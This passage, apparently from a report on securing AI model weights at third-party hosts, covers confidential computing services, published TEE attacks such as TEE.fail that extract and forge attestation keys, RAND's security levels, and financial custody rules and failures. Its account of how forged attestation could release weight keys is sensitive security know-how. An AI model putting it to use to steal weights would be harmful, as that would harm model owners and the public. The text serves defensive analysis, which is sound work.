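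Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted, whose stated purpose is to protect customers' prompts and the model's responses. It runs the model in a confidential virtual machine with an Nvidia GPU. The customer's software checks the attestation result before sending anything, and encrypts each request so that only the enclave can read it. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud provider can read the requests, but Cohere makes no comparable promise about its weights. Cohere publishes the code and uses a reproducible build, so outsiders can check much more than they can at most hosts, although some firmware from the chip makers and the cloud platform remains closed.

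| System | What it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Weights, prompts or both | Proposal |
| Nvidia's reference architecture | Weights and customers' data | Published blueprint with a validated example |
| Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal | Models and data on rented servers | Launched in October 2026 |
| Dell and SpaceXAI | Weights and customers' data | In use, according to Nvidia |
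| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts and responses | Commercial service |
| AWS's Mantle software on Bedrock | Customers' data, with attestation for services that handle weights | In use, according to AWS |

Anthropic helped write the white paper, but the paper does not report that Claude runs in such an enclave. Irregular's announcement presents the work as a step toward future systems. The EU's code of practice gives developers that sign it another reason to adopt the technology.

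### What the design leaves out

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design covers only inference. Training, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings also require access to the weights, and labs do some of this work on rented machines. The weights normally exist in readable form before the owner encrypts them for the enclave. The owner can tighten security on the training machines and destroy the readable copy afterwards, or train the model inside a TEE from the start. Asad and Grunseid's tests show that confidential training works on eight GPUs, but a frontier training run uses many thousands.

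The white paper also leaves out backups and the links between accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can now encrypt those links within a server. According to VentureBeat, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends this protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including all the connections between them. Models or training runs that span several racks still need protection for the network between the racks.

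The host can also switch the machines off at any time, since confidential computing protects secrecy and not availability.

The design depends above all on the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways the hardware could fail, including chip flaws, tampering before installation, and physical attacks on the server. An attacker who stole the key that signs attestation documents could forge a document for a fake enclave. The KMS would then release the key to the weights and log a seemingly ordinary, approved request, so the owner might never notice.

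The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make reading a protected program's data uneconomic, but not impossible, for whoever controls the machine. That may be enough for a company's payroll records, but an attacker could justify spending far more to get a frontier model's weights.

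## Physical attacks on confidential computing: TEE.fail and related research

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD server processors, using equipment that cost no more than about $1,000. Each attack requires someone to attach a small device to the server's memory. An outsider would struggle to do that in a guarded data center, but a host can do it at any time.

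The attacks target the trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor, not the GPU. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

### What each attack broke

WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and two British universities. Both attacks work on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Among Intel's products, they affect SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The two teams' devices cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

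WireTap exposed secrets in memory that SGX was supposed to protect. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out that the physical attacks of that period also extracted SGX's attestation keys, which sign statements about what code is running.

Battering RAM achieved more with cheaper equipment, a module that KU Leuven says cost under 50 euros. De Meulemeester (2026), one of its creators, reports that the team could read and change protected SGX memory at will and extract the key that SGX attestation relies on. On fully updated AMD servers, the team could forge attestation reports and plant lasting backdoors in protected virtual machines. SecurityWeek reports that AMD had already strengthened its defenses after BadRAM, an earlier attack that needed only $10 of equipment.

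A company could have avoided both attacks by moving to newer servers with DDR5, the current memory generation. A few weeks later, on October 28, 2025, the WireTap researchers and a colleague published TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. It also reports extracting secret keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

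The attack equipment cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier research. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), so a lone technician with a key to the room but no administrator account may be unable to carry out the attack.

TEE.fail also defeated Nvidia's attestation without needing to break into an Nvidia chip. Trust in the GPU rests on the main processor's attestation, according to Intel's documentation. By forging the processor's report, the researchers could present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They passed the check while running GPU workloads without protection. Their demonstrations used a programming tool and a chatbot interface, not a frontier model's secret weights.

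*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published by another team in May 2026, describes a software attack that requires no physical access. It extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. As the title suggests, anyone with that secret could presumably make an insecure machine appear to have the latest updates.

| Attack | Processors | What failed | Access and budget | Reported effect on Nvidia's attestation |
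|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel third-generation Xeon | Memory secrecy and attestation | Device on the memory; up to about $1,000 | None |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel third-generation Xeon; AMD servers with DDR4 | Memory secrecy and attestation | Device on the memory; under €50 | None |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Memory secrecy on both; attestation on Intel | Device on the memory and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Passed without any protection |
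| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Attestation | Software only | None |

### Why forged attestation is worse than one leaking server

A thief who steals data from a single server has to reach that particular machine and gets only what is on it. A stolen attestation key has much wider effects. Chuang and colleagues could use the key they stole to sign an attestation report for any computer, including one with no protection.

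A host with a forged attestation report could get the owner's key management system (KMS) to send the decryption key for the weights to a computer that only appears to be a genuine enclave. Nothing unusual would appear in the owner's log, and the real servers would keep working normally.

An attacker can also extract the attestation key from any genuine processor of an accepted type, including one they bought. Guards at the data center can't prevent that, so the model owner also has to check which processor's key signed the attestation.

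In one TEE.fail demonstration, researchers broke into the enclave on a single machine and obtained the master key for all of Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of about $57 million. Secret's validator machines all shared this key, which kept users' contracts confidential. A model owner that releases the same key to thousands of servers has a similar weakness, because the weights are only as safe as the least protected server.

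### What the chipmakers promise

Intel responded to TEE.fail by restating that its products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this type. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Intel also told the researchers that it could not repair the memory encryption on existing processors with an update.

The weakness exists because Intel gave up some memory encryption guarantees so that the server version of SGX could protect more memory. The earlier version, for personal computers, had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version can protect up to a terabyte. A future processor could restore the lost guarantees, but model owners would have to wait for it and then replace their servers.

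In a technical paper in April, Intel (2026) said it expects its TEEs to protect against software attacks by keeping memory secret, detecting changes and preventing an attacker from substituting old data. Against physical attacks, it promises only partial secrecy, at most partial protection against changes, and no protection against the substitution of old data. Memory stays secret if the attacker sees its encrypted contents just once, for example after pulling a memory module out of a server, but may not if the attacker can watch it while the server is running.

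Nvidia's position is less clear. Gu and colleagues write that its threat model covers an attacker who has physical access to the server, monitors traffic between the processor and GPU, and even removes the GPU. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to reach the memory inside. This exclusion is less worrying than Intel's because such an attack is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. But Nvidia's customers are still exposed to the cheaper attacks on the main processor, which Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

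The chipmakers made these exclusions before the attacks. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (June 2025) had already warned that users of protected virtual machines have to trust the facility that houses the hardware. This is reasonable for most cloud customers. A retailer, for example, worries about hackers and dishonest administrators, and is happy to leave the building's physical security to Amazon.

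Physical attacks are a much worse problem for a model owner whose weights run on a partner's servers, because the host has physical access to the hardware. TEE.fail advises that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". A lab that adopted confidential computing to avoid trusting its host therefore still has to trust the host not to tamper with the hardware.

### Locked rooms and known locations

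The usual reply to physical attacks is that servers stand in locked, monitored buildings. Cameras, escorts and tamper-evident seals make it harder to attach a device unnoticed. These measures work best if someone other than the host checks them, since a host could switch off its own cameras or let its own engineers in.

Physical security also has to be connected to attestation, because ordinary attestation shows what code is running but not where. Several companies and research groups have tried to make attestation show location too.

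Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at the blockchain company Flashbots, combine the processor's report with one from a security chip that the cloud company has certified. If the two match, the customer can conclude that the program is running in the cloud company's data center and not on an attacker's premises. They built a version for Intel servers on Google Cloud, but it would need changes for AMD's processors, which do not record enough about the software running after startup.

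Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simpler defense based on each processor's unique identification number. The organization that manages the machine signs a certificate for that number, and the customer checks that the number in the attestation report matches the certificate before releasing a key. A stolen attestation key doesn't defeat this check, because a separate certificate from the chipmaker ties the key to the processor it came from. The check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel systems. The design also covers AMD and Arm processors.

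| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit for a model owner |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's key for cloud companies (VLEK) | The cloud company, with a key derived from a secret that AMD manages | AMD processors only; meant for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner or a service acting for it | Intel processors only; no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement |
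| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud company, through a certified security chip | Assumes the company won't tamper with its own machines |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that manages the machine | Does not cover physical tampering at that organization's own site |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations, by majority vote | Registration is slow and may require a witness on site |

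Most of these methods rely on the host to vouch for itself. Rezabek and colleagues openly treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", arguing that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. This argument, like NCC Group's similar one about AWS, is less convincing when the host builds competing models.

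The Proof of Cloud Alliance avoids this problem by having outsiders confirm where each machine is. TEE.fail suggests accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places, and a model owner could keep its own list of them. An owner that leases whole clusters could record each processor's number while its own staff watch the installation.

Even then, the list only shows that the request comes from a processor the owner once approved. If the host later extracts that processor's attestation key, the reports it forges will carry the right number. Tying attestation to a location therefore keeps outsiders from using their own hardware, but does little to stop whoever controls the approved location.

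### How quickly an owner can withdraw trust

A model owner can limit the damage from a stolen attestation key by refusing to accept it. Normally, someone has to report the compromised machine to the chipmaker, which then revokes its certificate, and Sakurai warns that this may take time. An organization that issues its own certificates can revoke one in moments, and a model owner that keeps its own list of accepted processors can delete an entry just as quickly.

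Intel's scheme is slower by design, with no direct way to revoke a single endorsement. For this reason, the draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) recommends short validity periods. Yet Intel's software sets the period to five years unless the issuer changes it, so a host could sell or move a server long before its endorsement expires. The draft recommends resetting the processor's identity when the machine changes owners, which makes the old endorsement useless.

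A factory reset before first use would also help with used or tampered hardware. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod worried that someone could extract a processor's attestation key months or years before a company installs the processor. Sakurai suggests a factory reset at installation for this reason.

But revocation is useful only after someone discovers the theft. The Intel machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked still had fully trusted status, so the owner would have had no warning from attestation. If the thief has already used the forged report to obtain the key to the weights, revoking the attestation key won't undo the theft. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key protects later copies but not the one the thief decrypted.

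### What protection remains

Confidential computing is still most useful against the host's remote administrators. None of the three attacks from 2025 works over a network alone, and Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, found that TEEs withstand a compromised operating system but not cheap physical attacks. They also protect against a hacker who steals an administrator's login, who is probably a more common threat than a physical attacker.

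The protection against administrators is incomplete. The attack on EPYC Milan needs no physical access, and Gu and colleagues list a dozen studies that found flaws in Intel's or AMD's protected virtual machines. A model owner can require current firmware before releasing a key, but refusing Milan altogether would be safer, since an up-to-date report may no longer prove anything.

Confidential computing still prevents the easiest thefts by an on-site technician. A stolen disk holds only encrypted weights, and a memory module taken from a server should be unreadable too. To use TEE.fail, the technician would have to attach the device unnoticed and control the server's operating system. A host can make this harder by never giving one person both physical access and administrator rights.

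The technician would then need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the owner's KMS. The owner can leave a lone thief few opportunities by accepting requests only from listed processors, over expected connections and at planned times. The fall in the equipment's price from about $170,000 to under $1,000 matters most here, because an individual employee, or whoever is bribing one, can now afford it.

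The price hardly matters to a host acting as a company, since even the old figure was about 0.2% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Unlike the technician, the host controls the building and the network, stores the encrypted weights, and can employ hardware specialists. On machines where it doesn't run the operating system, it can restart a server with its own software, or extract a key from an approved server that it has taken out of service under the pretext of repairs. Attestation tied to the host's data center wouldn't detect this, because the request would come from that data center.

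Confidential computing makes such a theft harder to carry out and harder to excuse. At an ordinary host, an engineer could copy the weights from memory with a routine debugging tool and later call it a mistake. Breaking into an enclave would take planning, special equipment and several people who knew its purpose. Any of them could report it, and a court could easily find that the theft was willful. The risk of exposure should discourage a cautious company, but a determined host could still take the weights.

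## Facilities built against state attackers: RAND's Security Level 5

A host that controls the building can attack the hardware meant to keep it from accessing the weights. One response is to put the weights in a building where nobody, including its operator, can easily reach them. The strictest designs aim for Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's 2024 scale. SL5 is meant to defend against the most capable states' top-priority operations. RAND wrote its requirements for AI companies, but several of the requirements restrict what a host could do, and some would exclude it entirely.

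### What RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5

At SL4, RAND wants the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that creates the encryption key itself and never releases it. The TEE may run only audited, signed code, which may output only the model's answers. The TEE must also withstand physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet do this, and a year later TEE.fail and similar attacks showed that Intel's and AMD's server processors did not either.

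The other SL4 measures are more traditional. Guards and electronic systems watch every route to the machines, and no individual or pair can enter without further approval. Phones and laptops are not allowed inside. Changes to the code that handles the weights are held for at least 24 hours so that several people can see and block them. The security team has about 100 people, including some who can find unknown flaws in widely used software.

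RAND also wants hardware to limit the total amount of data leaving the protected area, and suggests a yearly cap of about 5% of the size of the weights. For one terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At roughly 4 bytes of text per token, the whole installation could send out about 400 tokens a second, far too few for a popular chatbot. An owner could run many separately protected copies, but would then have more to guard. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were very useful and cost little, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly hamper legitimate work.

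SL5 allows two ways to store the weights. One is a completely isolated network, where no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month, and only after several people review the data. The other is a sealed, tamperproof module that can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. RAND expected public services to need the module but knew of no existing version. SL5 also requires armed guards, frequent inspections of every device, and a dedicated team that searches for new flaws. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

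### How much of this a host could provide

Starting at SL2, RAND recommends guarding data centers and admitting only authorized people. Its conditions for rented machines become stricter at SL3, where a company that stores weights in the cloud should use a network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS's government cloud, and machines it doesn't share with other customers. The company or a specialist firm, rather than the building's owner, should guard the data center.

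At SL4, RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet the storage requirements, though a more "boutique" one might. The owner's machines would need at least a dedicated room. RAND also says that third parties must never have access to the weights or the protected area. Taken literally, this rules out arrangements like Bedrock, where AWS runs the model in its own account, unless the hardware actually keeps AWS out. The rule would also exclude the host's repair technicians.

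The experts RAND interviewed agreed much less about these upper levels than about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

Later work has turned parts of RAND's outline into building and purchasing requirements. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. Its members include AI labs' security staff, data center operators and chip providers. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force wants US labs to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

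*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, covers the measures that take years to prepare. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main intended user is a lab that is close to automating its own research and whose best model is worth more for internal use than for sale.

This explains the draft's biggest departure from RAND, a ban on all outside network connections and publicly accessible systems. A model in such a facility therefore could not serve customers over the internet. If the owner later released the model through a cloud company, the released copy would not have SL5 protection.

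| | RAND's SL4 | RAND's SL5 | Task Force draft, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | A few, through simple dedicated hardware | Isolated network, or sealed modules for public services | None |
| Limit on outgoing data | About 5% of the weights' size per year | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network | Hardware limit, figure undecided |
| Entry | Nobody enters alone or in pairs without further approval | Armed guards; nobody works alone | Two people with top clearance; escorts for everyone else |
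| Building | At least a separate room | Protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence | Adapted US standards for intelligence facilities |

Within the isolated network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves". Each is a group of machines in a single building, much larger than the enclaves inside a processor. Staff can't write and run code there interactively, because all code must first pass tests and be signed. Large transfers between buildings must use encrypted disks or similar media.

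The draft doesn't require the lab to own the building, but every site has to meet the same rules, and suppliers have to pass their security duties on to their subcontractors. A host's technician without the top clearance would need a constant escort, and the lab would log everything the technician did.

The draft also calls for accelerators that control their own memory, so that even an administrator with full rights on the host server cannot read it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a TEE in the main processor. Chipmakers would have to design the missing features into future chips, and customers have to ask for them years in advance.

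Other researchers have extended the security levels to threats other than weight theft. A later RAND report defines five levels for protecting algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes SL4 and SL5 protections against backdoors and tampering. Both extensions matter for hosting because someone who controls the machines might alter a model or learn how it works without taking a complete copy.

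### The field-wide agenda of July 2026

For data centers that the model owner doesn't control, Gekker and colleagues recommend confidential computing. They report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring it to live services on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS. But they say the gap between demonstrations and working systems is substantial. The obstacles include managing keys at scale and investigating an incident when nobody can look inside the enclave.

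One group of experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamperproof module for weights eighth. The module closely resembles the one RAND described in 2024, and it still needed to be designed and built. For weights held at a host, it could matter more than a secure building because it would protect them even from the people who run the building.

Neither project is on the separate list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, which took into account difficulty and work already under way. Government-supported background checks for people with sensitive access ranked tenth. These rankings reflect the views of only 21 people, 14 who took part in the scoring workshop and seven others who rated the difficulty. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs and could profit from some of the recommendations.

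### Estimates of where the labs stand

As far as the public record shows, no frontier lab has published an independent assessment of its security level on RAND's scale. The available figures are outsiders' estimates and one company's own statement.

In *Security*, a talk on May 30, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might be starting on SL4 and that some were much further behind. She leads the Task Force, which works with the labs, but stressed that this was her own estimate and that none of it was public.

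The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, written after Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. There was little evidence for this guess because OpenAI had said nothing substantive about its security. The post calls Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible, although the company did not justify it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the Mythos incident of April 2026, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3.

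| Date | Who made the estimate | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most labs between SL2 and SL3 | Personal judgment |
| After May 2025 | *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* | OpenAI slightly above SL2 | Guess from public statements |
| After May 2025 | Google DeepMind, about itself | SL2 | Company's claim |
| After April 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Frontier companies broadly at SL3 | General judgment of the industry |

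The later estimate is higher, but different people made it using different methods, so it is weak evidence of progress. The estimates describe labs, not their hosts. By RAND's reasoning, a copy in a less secure place undermines the protection of all the others, so a lab with SL3 offices and an SL2 host would have SL2 protection for any model it ran on that host.

### The case for a site the owner controls

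A lab that controls a site can choose the guards, watch the servers being installed and keep the entry logs itself. It can also enforce the limit on outgoing data, which a host could otherwise raise or bypass. A rival could no longer remove a server under the pretext of repairs. Contracts and confidential computing offer the least protection at these points when the host company itself is the attacker.

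Some protections must be built in from the start. The Task Force's draft requires walls, floor and ceiling to form a continuous barrier, with shielding to contain the faint radio signals computers give off. Ordinary data centers have had little reason to include this. A gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against such leaks outside classified sites.

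A lab could control a facility without owning it by leasing a whole building, or a separate hall with its own entrance, and posting its own guards at the door. The Anthropic Direct program is a partial step toward this arrangement, though Anthropic has not described who controls entry to its sites.

### The case against

Nobody seems to know what an SL5 facility would cost. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from another think tank, recommends a small pilot to test the feasibility and cost of advanced security for inference. Researchers would also be less productive, since they could not freely run code on the weights or bring a phone to work.

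SL5 may also arrive too late. The Task Force aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, but in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its own successors. If he is right, the models that most need such a facility could exist before the facility does.

Labs are also short of chips now and would find it hard to hold new ones back until a secure building was ready. The rule that each weight enclave must fit in one building makes this worse. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may make training across several sites infeasible and list this as an open question.

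Engineers may resist as well. Thiergart said in her talk that few of them would move to the desert to work beside a data center, and that US government clearances take too long for the industry. To address the first problem, the later draft allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, with encrypted links to the data center.

A large cloud company may also be better at security than a lab. Google already employs a team, Project Zero, that searches for unknown flaws, and RAND cites it as a model for the team SL5 requires. A lab opening its first data center would have to hire such people while learning to run a guarded site. Weights might be safer from hackers and thieves with Google or AWS than in a lab's own new building. The lab's building would probably be safer if the current host were one of the weaker companies in the SemiAnalysis test.

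However, the cloud company's skill does not protect against the cloud company itself. The case for a dedicated site is therefore strongest for a lab's most dangerous unreleased models, which need no public connection and which a competing host would most want. For a model already sold through several clouds, a secure building would protect only one of many copies.

### The owner's own insiders and suppliers

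Linwei Ding copied files from a company that owns its data centers, so owning the site did not prevent the theft. RAND's experts estimated a 60% to 80% chance that a typical criminal syndicate or similar group could bribe its way into an arbitrary target, and a chance above 80% for the most capable states. A well-defended lab should resist bribery better than an arbitrary target, but attackers would still have reason to bribe its staff.

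The Task Force's draft requires people with the highest access to undergo a new background check every 13 months, and requires two people to approve operations on the weights. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state, because companies can't see what government investigators can. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely employers can monitor staff.

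The lab would still buy its chips, network equipment and much of its software from others. According to the draft, someone who altered a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection, so labs should test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Software is also hard to check. Leading labs can have up to billions of lines of code, according to IFP, a think tank that has proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

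An owned site could also receive less outside scrutiny than a rented one. The draft lets the lab's own chief security officer or site manager certify the building, and lists as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. At a rented site, the host has its own records and reasons to dispute a lab's account of a theft. IAPS suggests that the US National Security Agency offer voluntary help with detecting threats to developers and to data centers that hold frontier weights. This would bring in outsiders who know about state attackers, but only at companies that invited them.

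## Custody in finance: rules, failures and what carries over to weights

Few labs could keep every copy of a model in their own guarded buildings, so hosts will continue to hold weights that belong to someone else. Finance has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Most investors leave their shares and bonds with a custodian, usually a bank or broker, whose staff could in principle sell or pledge them. The law imposes detailed duties on custodians, so customers don't have to negotiate each protection themselves.

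These duties rely on five devices. Segregation keeps customers' assets apart from the custodian's own. Reconciliation compares separate records of the same assets, and independent examination has an outsider check them. Split control prevents one person or firm from moving assets alone. Strict liability makes the custodian replace lost assets even if it was not careless.

### The US rule for investment advisers

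Rule 206(4)-2 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) restricts how investment advisers may hold clients' money. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an adviser has custody if it holds a client's funds or securities or has any authority to obtain them. An adviser with permission to withdraw money from a client's bank account therefore has custody, even if it never does so.

A host that runs inference, as AWS does on Bedrock, would easily fit a similar definition. A landlord whose technicians could reach the weights only by breaking the rules is harder to classify. Anthropic and its critic disagreed over the same distinction between being allowed to reach the weights and being able to.

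The adviser must place clients' assets with a qualified custodian, such as a bank or a registered broker. Each client has a separate account, or the adviser keeps an account that contains only clients' assets. The adviser must have good reason to believe that the custodian sends each client a statement at least every quarter. Clients can then compare the custodian's figures with the adviser's, which makes it harder for the adviser to invent a balance.

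An independent accountant also examines the assets once a year without warning, on a date that the accountant chooses and varies from year to year. If the accountant finds a material discrepancy, it has one business day to tell the SEC. An accountant who resigns or loses the job must file a statement within four business days explaining any problems with the examination that contributed to the departure. An adviser therefore can't quietly replace an accountant who raises problems. The SEC's *Rule 206(4)-2 (2025) Supporting Statement* (2025) confirms that the annual surprise examination still applies.

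The rule is stricter when the adviser or a related company acts as the custodian. The accountant must then be regularly inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that supervises auditors. The custodian also needs a yearly report on whether its internal controls work. The SEC added these requirements after Bernard Madoff's fraud, in which his own firm held his clients' accounts and a tiny accounting firm approved its books.

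An adviser can avoid the surprise examination if it has custody only through a related company that is operationally independent. The adviser's creditors must have no claim on the client assets, and its staff must have no access to them. Staff at the two companies who have access to client assets can't share supervisors, and the adviser's staff can't work for the related company or share its premises.

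### The US rule for brokers

Rule 15c3-3, the customer protection rule, covers brokers that hold customers' securities and cash. According to the SEC's *Rule 15c3-3 2023 Supporting Statement* (2023), many brokers mishandled customers' assets between 1967 and 1970 because they kept poor records and did not adequately separate these assets from their own. When the stock market fell in 1969 and 1970, many firms that were short of capital used their customers' money.

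Brokers must keep possession or control of securities that customers have fully paid for. eCFR's *Customer protection*, the current rule, requires brokers to check their books each business day. If a broker has pledged a customer's shares for its own loan, for example, it has until the next business day to order their release, then two more business days to get them back. If a physical count finds a shortage, the broker has 45 days from the count to resolve it or buy replacement securities.

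Customers' cash has its own protection. A broker adds up what it owes customers and subtracts certain amounts that customers owe it. If it owes $800 million and can subtract $500 million, it must keep at least $300 million in a special reserve account. The bank holding the account must agree in writing that the money is for customers only and that the bank has no claim on it. Cash at a bank affiliated with the broker doesn't count toward the reserve. A broker that misses a required deposit must notify the SEC immediately.

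### The EU duty to return what is lost

Alternative investment funds in the EU, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, must appoint a depositary to safeguard their assets. The depositary must keep accurate records and segregated accounts (Better Regulation, 2020). A depositary that delegates custody to another firm must also reconcile its records with that firm's as often as necessary.

If the depositary or its delegate loses a financial instrument, the depositary must return an identical one or the corresponding amount of money without undue delay. Linklaters, a law firm, calls this unusually strong rule "near strict liability". *Depositary liability for loss of financial instruments held in custody* shows that the UK kept this duty after leaving the EU.

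A depositary can escape liability only by proving that the loss came from an outside event. Under the UK's version, *Article 101 Liability discharge*, it must show that neither it nor its delegate caused the event by any act or omission, and that it could not reasonably have prevented the event despite taking every precaution expected of a diligent depositary. The fund does not have to prove carelessness, which would be difficult because the depositary has most of the records.

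### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent changes concern cryptocurrency. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal to extend the adviser rule to almost all client assets. The Defiant's *SEC Crypto Custody Rewrite Enters White House Review* describes the replacement the agency was preparing in August 2026. In the meantime, SEC staff let advisers and funds keep crypto with state trust companies, which state banking authorities supervise, according to Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update October 2025*.

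The SEC released its new proposal on October 1, 2026. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) reports that the proposal would let advisers hold clients' crypto themselves in limited circumstances, partly because qualified custodians may not support a new crypto asset until many months after its launch. Shaw (2026), in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*, reports that authority to trade on a client's behalf would no longer trigger the custody requirements. The proposal is not final, and the public has 60 days to comment after its official publication.

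The SEC now requires brokers with average total credits (broadly, what they owe customers) of $500 million or more to calculate their reserve daily instead of weekly. The SEC postponed this change in July 2025, and CertFuel's *Customer Protection*, a study guide for finance exams, gives June 30, 2026, as the date it took effect.

SEC staff also explained in December 2025 how brokers can meet the possession requirement for crypto securities. This is the closest precedent for weights because the evidence of ownership, as the law firm King & Spalding points out, is a cryptographic key, a secret number that someone can copy without removing the original. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Statement on Custody of Crypto Asset Securities by Broker-Dealers* suggests that brokers respond by keeping exclusive control of the keys and comparing their books daily with the blockchain, the shared public record of transactions.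 A thief may copy a key unnoticed, but using it to take the asset leaves a record on the blockchain.

### MF Global: separate accounts with the same people in charge

MF Global was an American broker for futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a later date). Separate segregation rules protect futures customers, with a similar purpose to the SEC's. In October 2011, after the firm bet heavily on European government bonds, its lenders demanded more cash. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, found that MF Global unlawfully used nearly $1 billion of its customers' money to keep itself running.

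The customers' accounts were separate, but MF Global's own staff could transfer money out of them. The firm also kept a cushion of its own money there, which it was allowed to withdraw, so a transfer looked normal until the cushion ran out. Only an accurate, up-to-date calculation could show when that happened. OpenAI would have a similar difficulty with Microsoft, whose license makes some copying of the weights lawful.

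The firm's reports to the CFTC concealed the shortage. It came to light on the night of October 30, when MF Global was trying to sell itself to a competitor, and the firm filed for bankruptcy the next day. The court-appointed trustee estimated the total shortfall at about $1.6 billion, including money held abroad. By 2014 he had repaid customers in full, using assets recovered from affiliates and banks and what remained of the firm. The chief executive, Jon Corzine, later paid a $5 million penalty.

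### FTX: a custodian with a trading firm

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX exempted Alameda from the controls that stopped other customers from running up large debts. Alameda took billions of dollars in customer deposits and spent them on investments, loans and political donations.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and it could not pay. The judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison put customers' losses at $8 billion. Alameda would have failed every part of the SEC's test of operational independence, but the rule did not apply to FTX, which was based in the Bahamas.

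The bankruptcy plan approved in October 2024 promised most creditors about 118% of what FTX had owed them, valued in dollars on the day it failed. Crypto prices had risen since then, so a customer with one bitcoin would get about $20,000 when a bitcoin cost more than $60,000. Under a duty to return identical assets, like the EU depositary's, that customer would have received three times as much.

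SpaceX and Google host companies they compete with, which gives them the same kind of conflict of interest FTX had, though nobody has accused either of anything like FTX's conduct.

### Synapse: one ledger and nothing to compare it with

Synapse connected financial apps with banks. The banks held customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger showing how much belonged to each person. It went bankrupt in April 2024, and within weeks more than 100,000 people could not access their money.

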